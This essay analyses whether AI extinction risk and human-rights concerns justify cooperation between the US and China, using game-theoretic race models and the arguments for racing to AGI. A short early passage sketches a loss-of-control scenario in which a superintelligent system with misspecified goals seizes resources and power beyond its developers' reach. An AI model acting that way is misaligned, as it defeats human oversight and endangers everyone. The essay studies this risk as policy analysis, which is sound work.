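# AI's existential risks and human rights as reasons for international cooperation

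## The two claims and what they assume

There are two arguments for states to cooperate on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The catastrophe claim is that a sufficiently powerful AI system, wherever it is built, could cause human extinction or a catastrophe anywhere, so states must coordinate to prevent it. The rights claim is that AI that violates human rights becomes more likely if the major AI powers do not cooperate. Human rights are the protections, such as life, liberty and privacy, that every person holds against governments. The major AI powers are the states that host the most advanced AI development, above all the United States and China. The two claims often appear in the same speeches and declarations, but they rest on partly different premises, and either could be true without the other.

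The catastrophe claim grew out of the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about existential risks from 2002 onwards and devoted his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, to the danger from machines. It reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside preventing nuclear war and pandemics. They included the two most-cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as more than a hundred professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

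The sentence contains nothing about treaties. A person can accept it and still want their own country to build the most powerful systems first. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed it, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that both have argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies building these systems before authoritarian states do. Critics, some of them from Human Rights Watch, objected that scientists should address AI's known harms rather than speculative ones. Extinction and human rights therefore entered the public debate as rival concerns, so the idea that both support the same policy needs an argument.

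### Catastrophe, superintelligence and loss of control

A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or gravely harms people on a very large scale, though authors set different thresholds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set theirs at 100 million deaths, or something of comparable moral weight. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, set theirs at harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population, with humanity still able to recover.

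An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity could not recover. Bostrom (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. The second half of the definition includes futures in which people survive. Grey and Segerie count a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove as one of these, so some existential risks are also human rights disasters. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to". It can be defined by actual or expected outcomes, and by lost value or lost potential. The choice of definition hardly matters for extinction, but it matters more for a world in which people live comfortably without deciding anything.

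Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically or strategically important domains. Much of the literature is instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which at least matches the most competent people in every kind of mental work. Nobody has built ASI, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) concede in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that it has no agreed definition and that no one is certain it is possible.

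Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes how this could happen. Developers build an ASI to pursue goals on its own, because a system that waits for instructions has less military value. They specify the goals imperfectly, or the system forms a distorted version of them in training. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and power, so the system acquires both. By the time the developers see that something is wrong, the system is more capable than the armed forces they could send against it.

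Misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, requires no such failure. A small group that wants to start a pandemic might no longer need a team of specialists if an AI system can help it design a new pathogen. The system would be doing what its users asked, and the disease would spread through travel like any other.

### The premises of the catastrophe claim

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. An AI catastrophe could start in any state at or near the front of AI development.
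2. The harm would cross borders.
3. No state can prevent such a catastrophe alone.
4. Competition between states weakens the precautions that each of them takes.
5. An agreement between states could restore those precautions.

The conclusion that states *must* coordinate also assumes that the harm an agreement averts would outweigh its drawbacks. This assumption needs its own support, since a halt to development would also delay whatever good the technology could do in medicine, science and the economy.

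The likelihood of a catastrophe is unsettled. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, and that between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disasters of this magnitude. They add that such studies are very uncertain. A survey of opinion also does not measure risk. But the argument does not depend on a high probability. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the probability. They argue that anyone who wants to race because ASI would overpower every army on Earth must also accept that losing control of it would be ruinous, including for the winner.

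That harm to the winner makes safety a matter for economics as well as engineering. Economists call a good public when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can shut others out. A stable climate is the usual example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. A company or state that tests its systems for longer bears the whole burden of the delay, while everyone in the world benefits from the lower risk. Each therefore has a reason to leave the work to others (free-riding), and the total effort falls short of what all of them would prefer. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a former research centre at Oxford, expected nations to underinvest in reducing all kinds of disaster risk for the same reason.

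Conversely, unsafe development creates an externality, a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision. If a government accepts a small chance of worldwide disaster in return for a military lead, it alone gains the lead, while eight billion people bear the risk.

Competition makes this worse, as Katzke and Futerman show in an example with invented figures. Suppose the United States is about to build ASI and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 per cent. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China builds ASI, resulting in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, which it regards as equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will build. One can also reverse the example. If a credible agreement cut the 20 per cent to 5, the same government would hold back from the same motive. The premise that an agreement could restore precautions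 therefore does not assume altruism. It does depend on verification, meaning a way for each party to check that the other is complying, because an agreement that China could secretly break would leave the risk at roughly 20 per cent.

The most disputable premise is that no state can prevent a catastrophe alone. Whether this is true depends on what kind of public good safety is, and Blomquist and colleagues describe several. Disease control depends on the weakest link, because an outbreak in one careless country reaches the careful ones. If AI safety works the same way, the premise holds. Other public goods need only a single success. One laboratory might discover a reliable way to control ASI and give it to everybody, and a rich state might find it worthwhile to fund that discovery whatever other states did. But a method protects people only where developers use it, and a developer in a hurry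 may skip it. One state might therefore make the discovery alone, but it could not ensure that developers everywhere used the method unless it gained the power to force other states to comply. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, makes the narrower claim that *some* global-scale risks from AI are manageable only through international cooperation.

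The view that AI safety is a public good has attracted scientists from both East and West. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that a group of them called on states to agree on emergency measures and to create an international body for AI safety authorities. One difficulty with this view is that research that makes AI safer often makes it more capable too. A technique for reading what goes on inside a system helps its overseers and may also help engineers build a stronger one, so a state that fears its rival has a motive to keep the technique secret. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that when a problem is everyone's responsibility, no one may take responsibility for it. A handful of states and companies produce most of the risk and are best placed to reduce it.

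### The premises of the rights claim

"Rights-violating AI" can mean three things, and arguments about it go wrong when people confuse them. First, a government may use AI for repression or unlawful killing, for instance through mass surveillance of dissidents or weapons that select human targets without a lawful check. Second, a government or company may drop protections it would otherwise have kept, because a competitor moves faster without them. This can cause harm without anyone intending abuse, for instance through a hiring system that nobody tested for bias. Third, an AI that has escaped control may cause human extinction or disempowerment, which would end all rights because nobody would be left who could exercise them.

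The argument then has four premises:

1. States and companies can use AI, or lose control of it, in ways that violate human rights.
2. Respect for those rights costs speed, money or military advantage.
3. Rivalry between the major AI powers makes each less willing to bear that cost.
4. Cooperation would ease the rivalry, or bind the powers to limits that none of them would accept alone.

The human rights claim is only that violations are more likely without international cooperation, since courts, elections and a free press may also protect people. It is more modest than the catastrophe claim, but it depends heavily on the link between rivalry and abuse. A government that watches its citizens to stay in power would have the same motive even without a foreign rival.

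Both claims assume that competition weakens restraint and that an agreement could restore it, so evidence on either point bears on both. They differ in how much the harm crosses borders. If a state loses control of an ASI, its rival suffers too and so has a selfish reason to bargain beforehand. If a state spies on its own population, its rival loses little, and the government may count the spying as a gain. A state can also stop its own abuses without help, but it cannot protect itself from someone else's runaway system. Blomquist and colleagues do list human agency, including freedom from "automated oppression", among the goods that a global effort could protect. They also observe that talk of market failure tends to crowd out a rights-based view. This seems right, because the economics of public goods explains why states neglect shared dangers but does much less to explain why a government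 mistreats people it could treat well.

An agreement could therefore satisfy one claim but not the other. For example, two powers might halt ASI development but continue their surveillance unchanged. They might even run an ASI together without being accountable to anyone else.

The best-known argument against holding back is also based on human rights. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the most common fear behind the case for racing is that an authoritarian state would use ASI to dominate the world, spread its abuses and abolish free elections. Katzke and Futerman take that fear seriously but argue that a system that gave the United States dominance over other states would also give the few people in charge of it dominance over the United States. Both dangers could be real, and which is greater depends on who would control the winning system and under what checks.

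The catastrophe claim already implies that a lack of cooperation makes extinction more likely. If extinction counts as a rights violation, the rights claim follows by definition. The rights claim adds something new only where it concerns repression, unlawful killing and protections that governments or companies drop under competitive pressure.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help analyze whether rival states can be expected to restrain themselves. Two simple games dominate the debate. In each, two states decide separately whether to hold back or to race, meaning to speed up their AI development for fear that the other will succeed first. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

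In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these payoffs to reconstruct the reasoning of those who favour a race:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, when they could each have had 3 by holding back.

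In an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself and defects only for lack of trust. Katzke and Futerman think that ASI creates a game of this kind, with payoffs such as:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does not want to race if B holds back, because racing risks war, loss of control and upheaval at home even for a state with no competitor. The two stable outcomes are that both hold back or both race, since neither side would then gain by changing course alone.

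The payoffs in the two games determine how much A must trust B before holding back is the better choice. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. In the assurance game, holding back is worth 10*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better once *p* exceeds one ninth, about 11 per cent. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to exceed one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*, which is larger for every possible value of *p*, so no amount of trust is enough. These thresholds depend on the payoff numbers, which illustrate an order of preference and are not measurements.

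This is why the choice of game matters so much to both claims. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that every change of incentives that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves an assurance game, though the reverse does not hold. Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game, because players who will meet again can punish defection and reward restraint. But a race to ASI may happen only once if the winner gains lasting dominance.

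The same technology can also produce both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example in which a nuclear weapon costs 1 to build and lets a state take 2 from an unarmed rival. Building is a prisoner's dilemma, because both states build and both end up poorer. Using the weapons is an assurance game when each side can destroy the other. The distinction between building and using is less clear for ASI, because a builder could lose control of the system before anyone decides to use it.

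Researchers disagree about which game the major AI powers are in. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that it ends in mutual sabotage. For Roussel and colleagues, the answer depends mainly on how bad states believe loss of control would be compared with the winner's advantage, which is how much better off the first state to build ASI would be than the loser. Domestic repression may fit neither account. A government that wants surveillance tools whatever its rival does, and does not mind if the rival has them too, would be worse off under mutual restraint, and more trust between the two would not change that.

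### Forms of cooperation

"Cooperation" covers arrangements that demand very different things of a state. Two rivals could exchange warnings about accidents and go on racing at full speed, while a halt would require each to give up the lead it hopes for. The main proposals are:

- Incident notices: states tell one another promptly when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm.
- Shared testing: experts from several states examine advanced systems together or by common methods.
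- Red lines: states agree to prohibit a particular use or behaviour of AI outright.
- A verified moratorium: states halt the development of ASI and let others check that they have done so.
- Joint development: states build ASI, if they build it at all, in a single international project.

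## Formal models of a race between states

The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game are assumptions about what states want. Several researchers have instead derived the payoffs from features of the race, such as how much speed a state gains by skipping precautions and how much it would mind losing. Such models can show what would have to change for two rivals to hold back out of self-interest.

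### Capability, safety and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model from which the later ones start. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the race runs as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
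3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, since precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore causes a disaster 30 per cent of the time, however careful the losers were.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins safely, while one with *e* = 1 regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

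The size of *μ* determines whether skill or recklessness decides the race. A team gains at most one point by dropping every precaution, which is a large advantage if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but a very small one if they range from 0 to 20.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

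If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. The assumption of ignorance can be realistic, because a laboratory may know its budget and staff and still have no idea how hard the problem is.

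If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take care because they expect to win anyway, while weak teams take risks. The winner is then reckless only if it is weak, which requires every other team to be even weaker.

If every team has full information, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity (*e*) is 1. If the leader sets its safety at 0.5, the runner-up can overtake with a safety level just under 0.2. It has reason to do so, because it gains nothing if the leader wins and has an almost one-in-five chance of success if it overtakes. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, since the runner-up would then have to drop to zero. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a narrower lead chooses a lower level of safety.

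For *μ* = 1.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every column, and moving from two teams to five raises it. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than recklessness and each team knows only its own capability, because a strong team is then more likely to win.

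The effect of knowledge surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. As the first two rows show, knowing every team's capability is slightly more dangerous than knowing only one's own when the teams are bitter rivals, and slightly less dangerous when the rivalry is milder.

Risks of 50 per cent follow from the assumption that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so they are not a forecast. The model can support conclusions about the direction of each effect, and these favour cooperation, because building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects all reduce either enmity or the number of teams.

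### Luck and knowledge of the rival

In that model the highest score always wins. This suits a technology whose remaining steps everyone understands better than one that may depend on a lucky discovery. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up for two states but let chance play a part. A parameter called decisiveness, *m*, sets how strongly a lead in the score affects the outcome:

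chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

Here exp is the exponential function. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 73 per cent of the time if *m* is 10.

Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because a state has little reason to give up safety if doing so hardly improves its odds. Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for two states to know each other's capabilities. If they learn that they are far apart, both can relax, but if they learn that they are close, each cuts safety to edge ahead. The first effect is stronger at low decisiveness, which makes open knowledge safer than secrecy, while secrecy is safer at high decisiveness. With enmity at 0.9 and *μ* at 1.44, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6.

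Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they did not have. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Hidden capabilities had led the United States, which wrongly thought it was behind, to gamble. By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 was a public demonstration that set off a sprint between two states that were in fact close. The missile case fits only in part, because a mistaken belief about being behind cannot explain why the United States went from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965, after it had discovered its lead.

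They also argue that decisiveness grows as research matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. Once it was clear how to build a bomb, governments turned to secrecy and speed. Openness about capabilities would therefore help most early in a race and could do harm near its end. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues assumed human-level AI was decades away and warned that hype about rapid progress might make states reckless. Governments that now expect a breakthrough within a few years would behave as if the race were decisive, whether or not they are right.

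Two of their extensions are relevant to AI. In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice every developer near the front tests powerful systems. In the first extension, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Both states then cut safety further because each receives a smaller share of the benefit of its own care, which is the free-rider problem of public goods.

In the other extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies are more averse to disaster than autocracies, because democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. A democracy then chooses a lower safety level against an autocracy than it would against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to take less care over safety. The assumption is plausible but untested for technology races.

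### When acceleration is the best reply to everything

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND (2025), gives an exact condition for the race to be a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less weight to reducing risk. One of them is sure to develop AGI, and the first to do so receives *A* while the other receives *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with a probability *x* below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm *c*, which represents misuse, loss of control or war.

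The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 40, and a slower country still wins one time in five. Two countries at the baseline pace expect 70 each. A country that accelerates alone expects 88 minus the shared cost *c*, so it gains by accelerating if *c* is below 18. If *c* is above 18, it prefers to stay at the baseline pace as long as the other does, and the race becomes an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

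The model makes the questionable assumption that once one country accelerates, both bear the full cost *c*, whether or not the other accelerates too. A country that slows down alone therefore cannot reduce the danger and only lowers its chance of coming first. In the example, a country whose rival accelerates gets 52 minus *c* if it slows down and 70 minus *c* if it also accelerates, so accelerating is the better choice even if *c* stands for extinction. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

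Their second model runs over many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries collect returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Cooperation can survive even when the prize outweighs the risk, provided that careful development yields enough more than acceleration before AGI arrives. Restraint becomes harder as governments come to believe AGI is nearer. In the example, setting *c* = 10 leaves a net temptation of 8. If the chance of AGI in any round is one in ten, careful development must yield about 0.9 more per round than a country would get by accelerating alone. If the chance is one in two, it must yield 8 more.

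Countries can also agree to punish a breach by accelerating permanently. When AGI is far off, this threat is enough to sustain restraint if restraint has a higher payoff per round than a mutual race. But a country cannot punish a breach it does not detect, so Abraham and colleagues conclude that aligned incentives will not produce cooperation without a way to verify it.

### A moratorium as a best reply

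Roussel and colleagues built their model to answer the objection that a moratorium on ASI would go against every state's self-interest. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, but its derivation is short enough for readers to check.

Two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each choose once between racing and pausing. Five quantities describe their situation:

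- The capability gap, Δ, is the Frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing to a safe rival is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled ASI, *C*, measures how bad a catastrophe is, in units of the value of a safe win. It may exceed 1.
- Uncertainty, *σ*, governs how far a lead in capability guarantees victory.
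- The safety level, *s*, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races. A victory by a racing state thus carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

A state *i* facing a rival *j* expects

P(*i* wins) × [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*] + P(*i* loses) × [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*]

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and each state loses *C* in a catastrophe, whichever state causes it. If both states make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/*σ*)). Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same formula but write 1/*m* instead of *σ*. A state that races while its rival pauses benefits as much as it would from an extra 0.15 of capability.

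One can now find the cost *C* at which a state is indifferent between pausing and racing. Write *L* for the state's own chance of losing when both choose alike, and *B* for (1 − *s*)/*σ*, the boost from racing. If the rival pauses, pausing is the better reply when

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

If the rival races, pausing is the better reply when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *L* − 1

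Roussel and colleagues call the first of these the cooperation threshold and the other the unilateral break threshold. The Frontrunner and the Laggard each have both, with different values of *L*, which makes four thresholds in all. Where *C* lies in relation to them determines which of four "worlds" the states are in:

| World | What is stable | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe is so costly that racing offers no worthwhile gain |
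| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each state would pause if it could rely on the other |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the rival's victory outweighs fear of catastrophe |
| Subversion | The Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races | The Frontrunner can afford caution, and the Laggard sees a chance to overtake |

Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, but also cases in which one state would pause if the other did, and races only because it knows the other will race.

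### The thresholds at parity

Suppose the two states are evenly matched, so that each has an even chance of winning if both make the same choice. Let *s* = 0.85, *σ* = 0.1 and *W* = 1.

If its rival pauses, a state that also pauses has an expected payoff of 0.5. Racing raises its chance of victory from 50 to about 82 per cent, but 15 per cent of those victories end in catastrophe, so its expected payoff is about 0.695 − 0.123*C*. This is below 0.5 when *C* exceeds roughly 1.6, which makes mutual pausing stable.

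Pausing looks much worse if the rival races. A state that pauses wins only 18 per cent of the time, and it gains little safety because the rival wins the other 82 per cent and carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The overall chance of catastrophe falls from 15 per cent to just over 12. That reduction outweighs the lost chance of victory only if *C* exceeds about 8.9, and above that level pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

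The formulas give the following thresholds for other settings, again at parity:

| Uncertainty *σ* | Winner's advantage *W* | Mutual pausing is stable above | Pausing pays whatever the rival does above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Greater uncertainty helps because it reduces the advantage of racing. At *σ* = 0.2, a lone racer wins 68 per cent of the time instead of 82 per cent.

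In the world of Trust, which lies between the two thresholds, a "stable" pause still depends on each state's confidence that the other will pause. If *C* is 2, comfortably above 1.6, the payoff function implies that a state should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent confident that the other will. At *C* = 5, it needs to be only 20 per cent confident. A government that has just become worried enough to consider a moratorium would therefore need very good verification before joining one, while a badly frightened government could accept weaker verification.

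A capability gap can make the leading state more willing to pause and the trailing state less so. If the Frontrunner has a lead of 0.2, with *σ* at 0.1 and *W* at 1, it wins 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice. With this lead, it pauses even against a racing rival once *C* exceeds about 1.4. The Laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the Frontrunner pauses, so it pauses only when *C* exceeds about 3.6. Between those two values, the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races, which is Subversion.

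*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) makes different assumptions and finds that a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

### How fear of a repressive rival enters

A government's fear of a rival's human rights record raises the winner's advantage in these models, although none of them has a human rights variable. If a government expects a victorious rival to censor, imprison or spy on its people, losing is worse than losing to a rival that would respect their liberties, even if the rival's ASI works perfectly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this fear appears as higher enmity.

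Suppose the states are at parity, *σ* = 0.1, and a government puts the cost of catastrophe at 1, which makes a catastrophe as bad as a safe win is good. If the winner's advantage, *W*, is 0.7, the government's threshold is about 0.8, so it will pause if its rival does. If *W* is 1, the threshold is 1.6, so it will race. The switch occurs at a *W* of about 0.77, even though the technology and the danger are the same in both cases. A mutual pause requires both states to be above their thresholds, so one state's fear of the winner's advantage can be enough to prevent it.

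A state at parity will join a mutual pause when it thinks the gap in value between losing and catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing. The ratio is about the same at both thresholds. When *W* is 1, losing is worth 0, and the threshold puts catastrophe 1.6 below losing and losing 1 below winning. When *W* is 0.7, losing is worth 0.3, and the two gaps are 1.1 and 0.7. A brutal rival lowers the ratio by bringing the value of losing closer to that of catastrophe. If a government sees no difference between being conquered and being extinct, the ratio is zero and it races.

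Concern for human rights can therefore work against an agreement by making restraint harder to sustain between the states whose restraint would matter most. It also suggests that a bargain would have to include some assurance about what the eventual winner could do to the loser, because a promise not to build ASI too fast would not change *W*.

The models are much less informative about how a government treats its own people, because they include only the decision-makers' payoffs. For example, two states could remain securely in Safe Harmony while both kept spying on dissidents.

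### What the assumptions do to the results

The claim that self-interest *always* defeats a moratorium is a claim about logic, so one coherent counterexample refutes it, and Roussel and colleagues provide one. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions, as do Katzke and Futerman by informal argument. But we cannot learn from a model whether the United States and China rate the harm from a catastrophe at 0.5 or at 5, and the policy that suits them depends on that number.

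The figure of 15 per cent is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on expert surveys. It determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it adds. At parity (with *σ* = 0.1 and *W* = 1), the thresholds become about 2.9 and 5.2 if the risk is 5 per cent, and 0.6 and 21 if it is 30 per cent. More dangerous racing thus makes a mutual pause easier to keep but pausing alone much harder, because a rival that takes such risks also pulls much further ahead. The model does not address whether skipping precautions adds speed in that proportion, which is an engineering question.

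Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always builds it. So *σ* actually measures how much luck affects which state builds it.

For the same reason, a mutual pause still ends with a winner. At parity and with *W* = 1, two pausing states each have an even chance of total victory or total defeat, so pausing together is worth only 0.5. This describes slow, perfectly safe development better than a halt. Suppose instead that a halt preserved the present balance of power, that both states valued this balance at 0.8, and that a state that broke the halt was certain to win. The expected payoff from racing would then be 0.85 − 0.15*C*, and the halt would hold once *C* exceeded about 0.3. If both states valued the balance at only 0.5, *C* would have to exceed 2.3. Governments' satisfaction with the status quo may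 therefore matter as much as their fear of ASI, but the published model leaves it out.

Treating each state as one player leaves out the motives of groups within it. Roussel and colleagues note that an American governing party also competes for re-election, which may reward quick technological success over the long-run national interest. Companies also have their own aims. Adding more states would probably leave less room for a moratorium, since extra teams generally raise the risk in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

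States also act on the cost they perceive, which may be higher or lower than the true cost. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived cost has been rising since 2023, citing expert warnings, polls, summit declarations and new government institutes for AI safety. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government has come near a particular threshold, since officials can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk with little sacrifice and keep racing. *C* is also relative to the value of victory, so it does not change if governments come to see ASI as both twice as dangerous and twice as rewarding.

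The assumption of a single move is perhaps the least realistic, since governments can watch one another and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that unfolds over time. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

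If the effective risk of disaster from racing is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, "pacing", in which the leader waits for safety research to catch up, is also an equilibrium. When the risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. If the firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both race and by 5 per cent when they pace, racing leaves both worse off once the risk it brings exceeds 5 per cent a year, although each may keep racing somewhat beyond that point for fear of the other. Faster safety research and more patience favour pacing, but in one version of the model, a race remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

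Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The fit is loose, because neither firm in their model ever wins outright. A firm that falls behind earns less but can catch up, whereas a state that loses a race to ASI may get no later chance to act. Repeated interaction does not always help states cooperate. In Root's game between the two powers, adding repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes intensifies competition, and cooperation becomes possible only after he also adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

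Information about rivals also has a different effect in a race that unfolds over time. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of a rival tends to increase the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. The results differ because teams in the first model choose their safety level once, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up to compete. Firms in the second model keep watching each other and can respond to a breach, but a long delay before new capabilities become visible lets a firm that cheats build a large lead first. An inspection system might get the benefit without the harm if it promptly reported whether a state had broken the agreed limit and revealed as little as possible about how close that state was to ASI.

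## The case for winning the race and the replies to it

Many people who want the United States to race accept that ASI could be dangerous but think losing the race would be worse. In the models' terms, they put the winner's advantage near its maximum and doubt that a rival's promises could reduce it.

### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, which has a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail". According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later. Those systems would accelerate every field of science and technology, which would give their owner decisive military superiority. He thought China was still competitive and feared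 that a Chinese victory could lead to a stable global totalitarian regime. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes an interview in which he counted the survival of liberal democracy among the stakes.

Official bodies reached similar conclusions. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended racing to AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Trump administration wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that the United States and its allies had to win the race. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, reports that many American policymakers and think tanks treat the competition as a zero-sum contest that the first to reach AGI will win.

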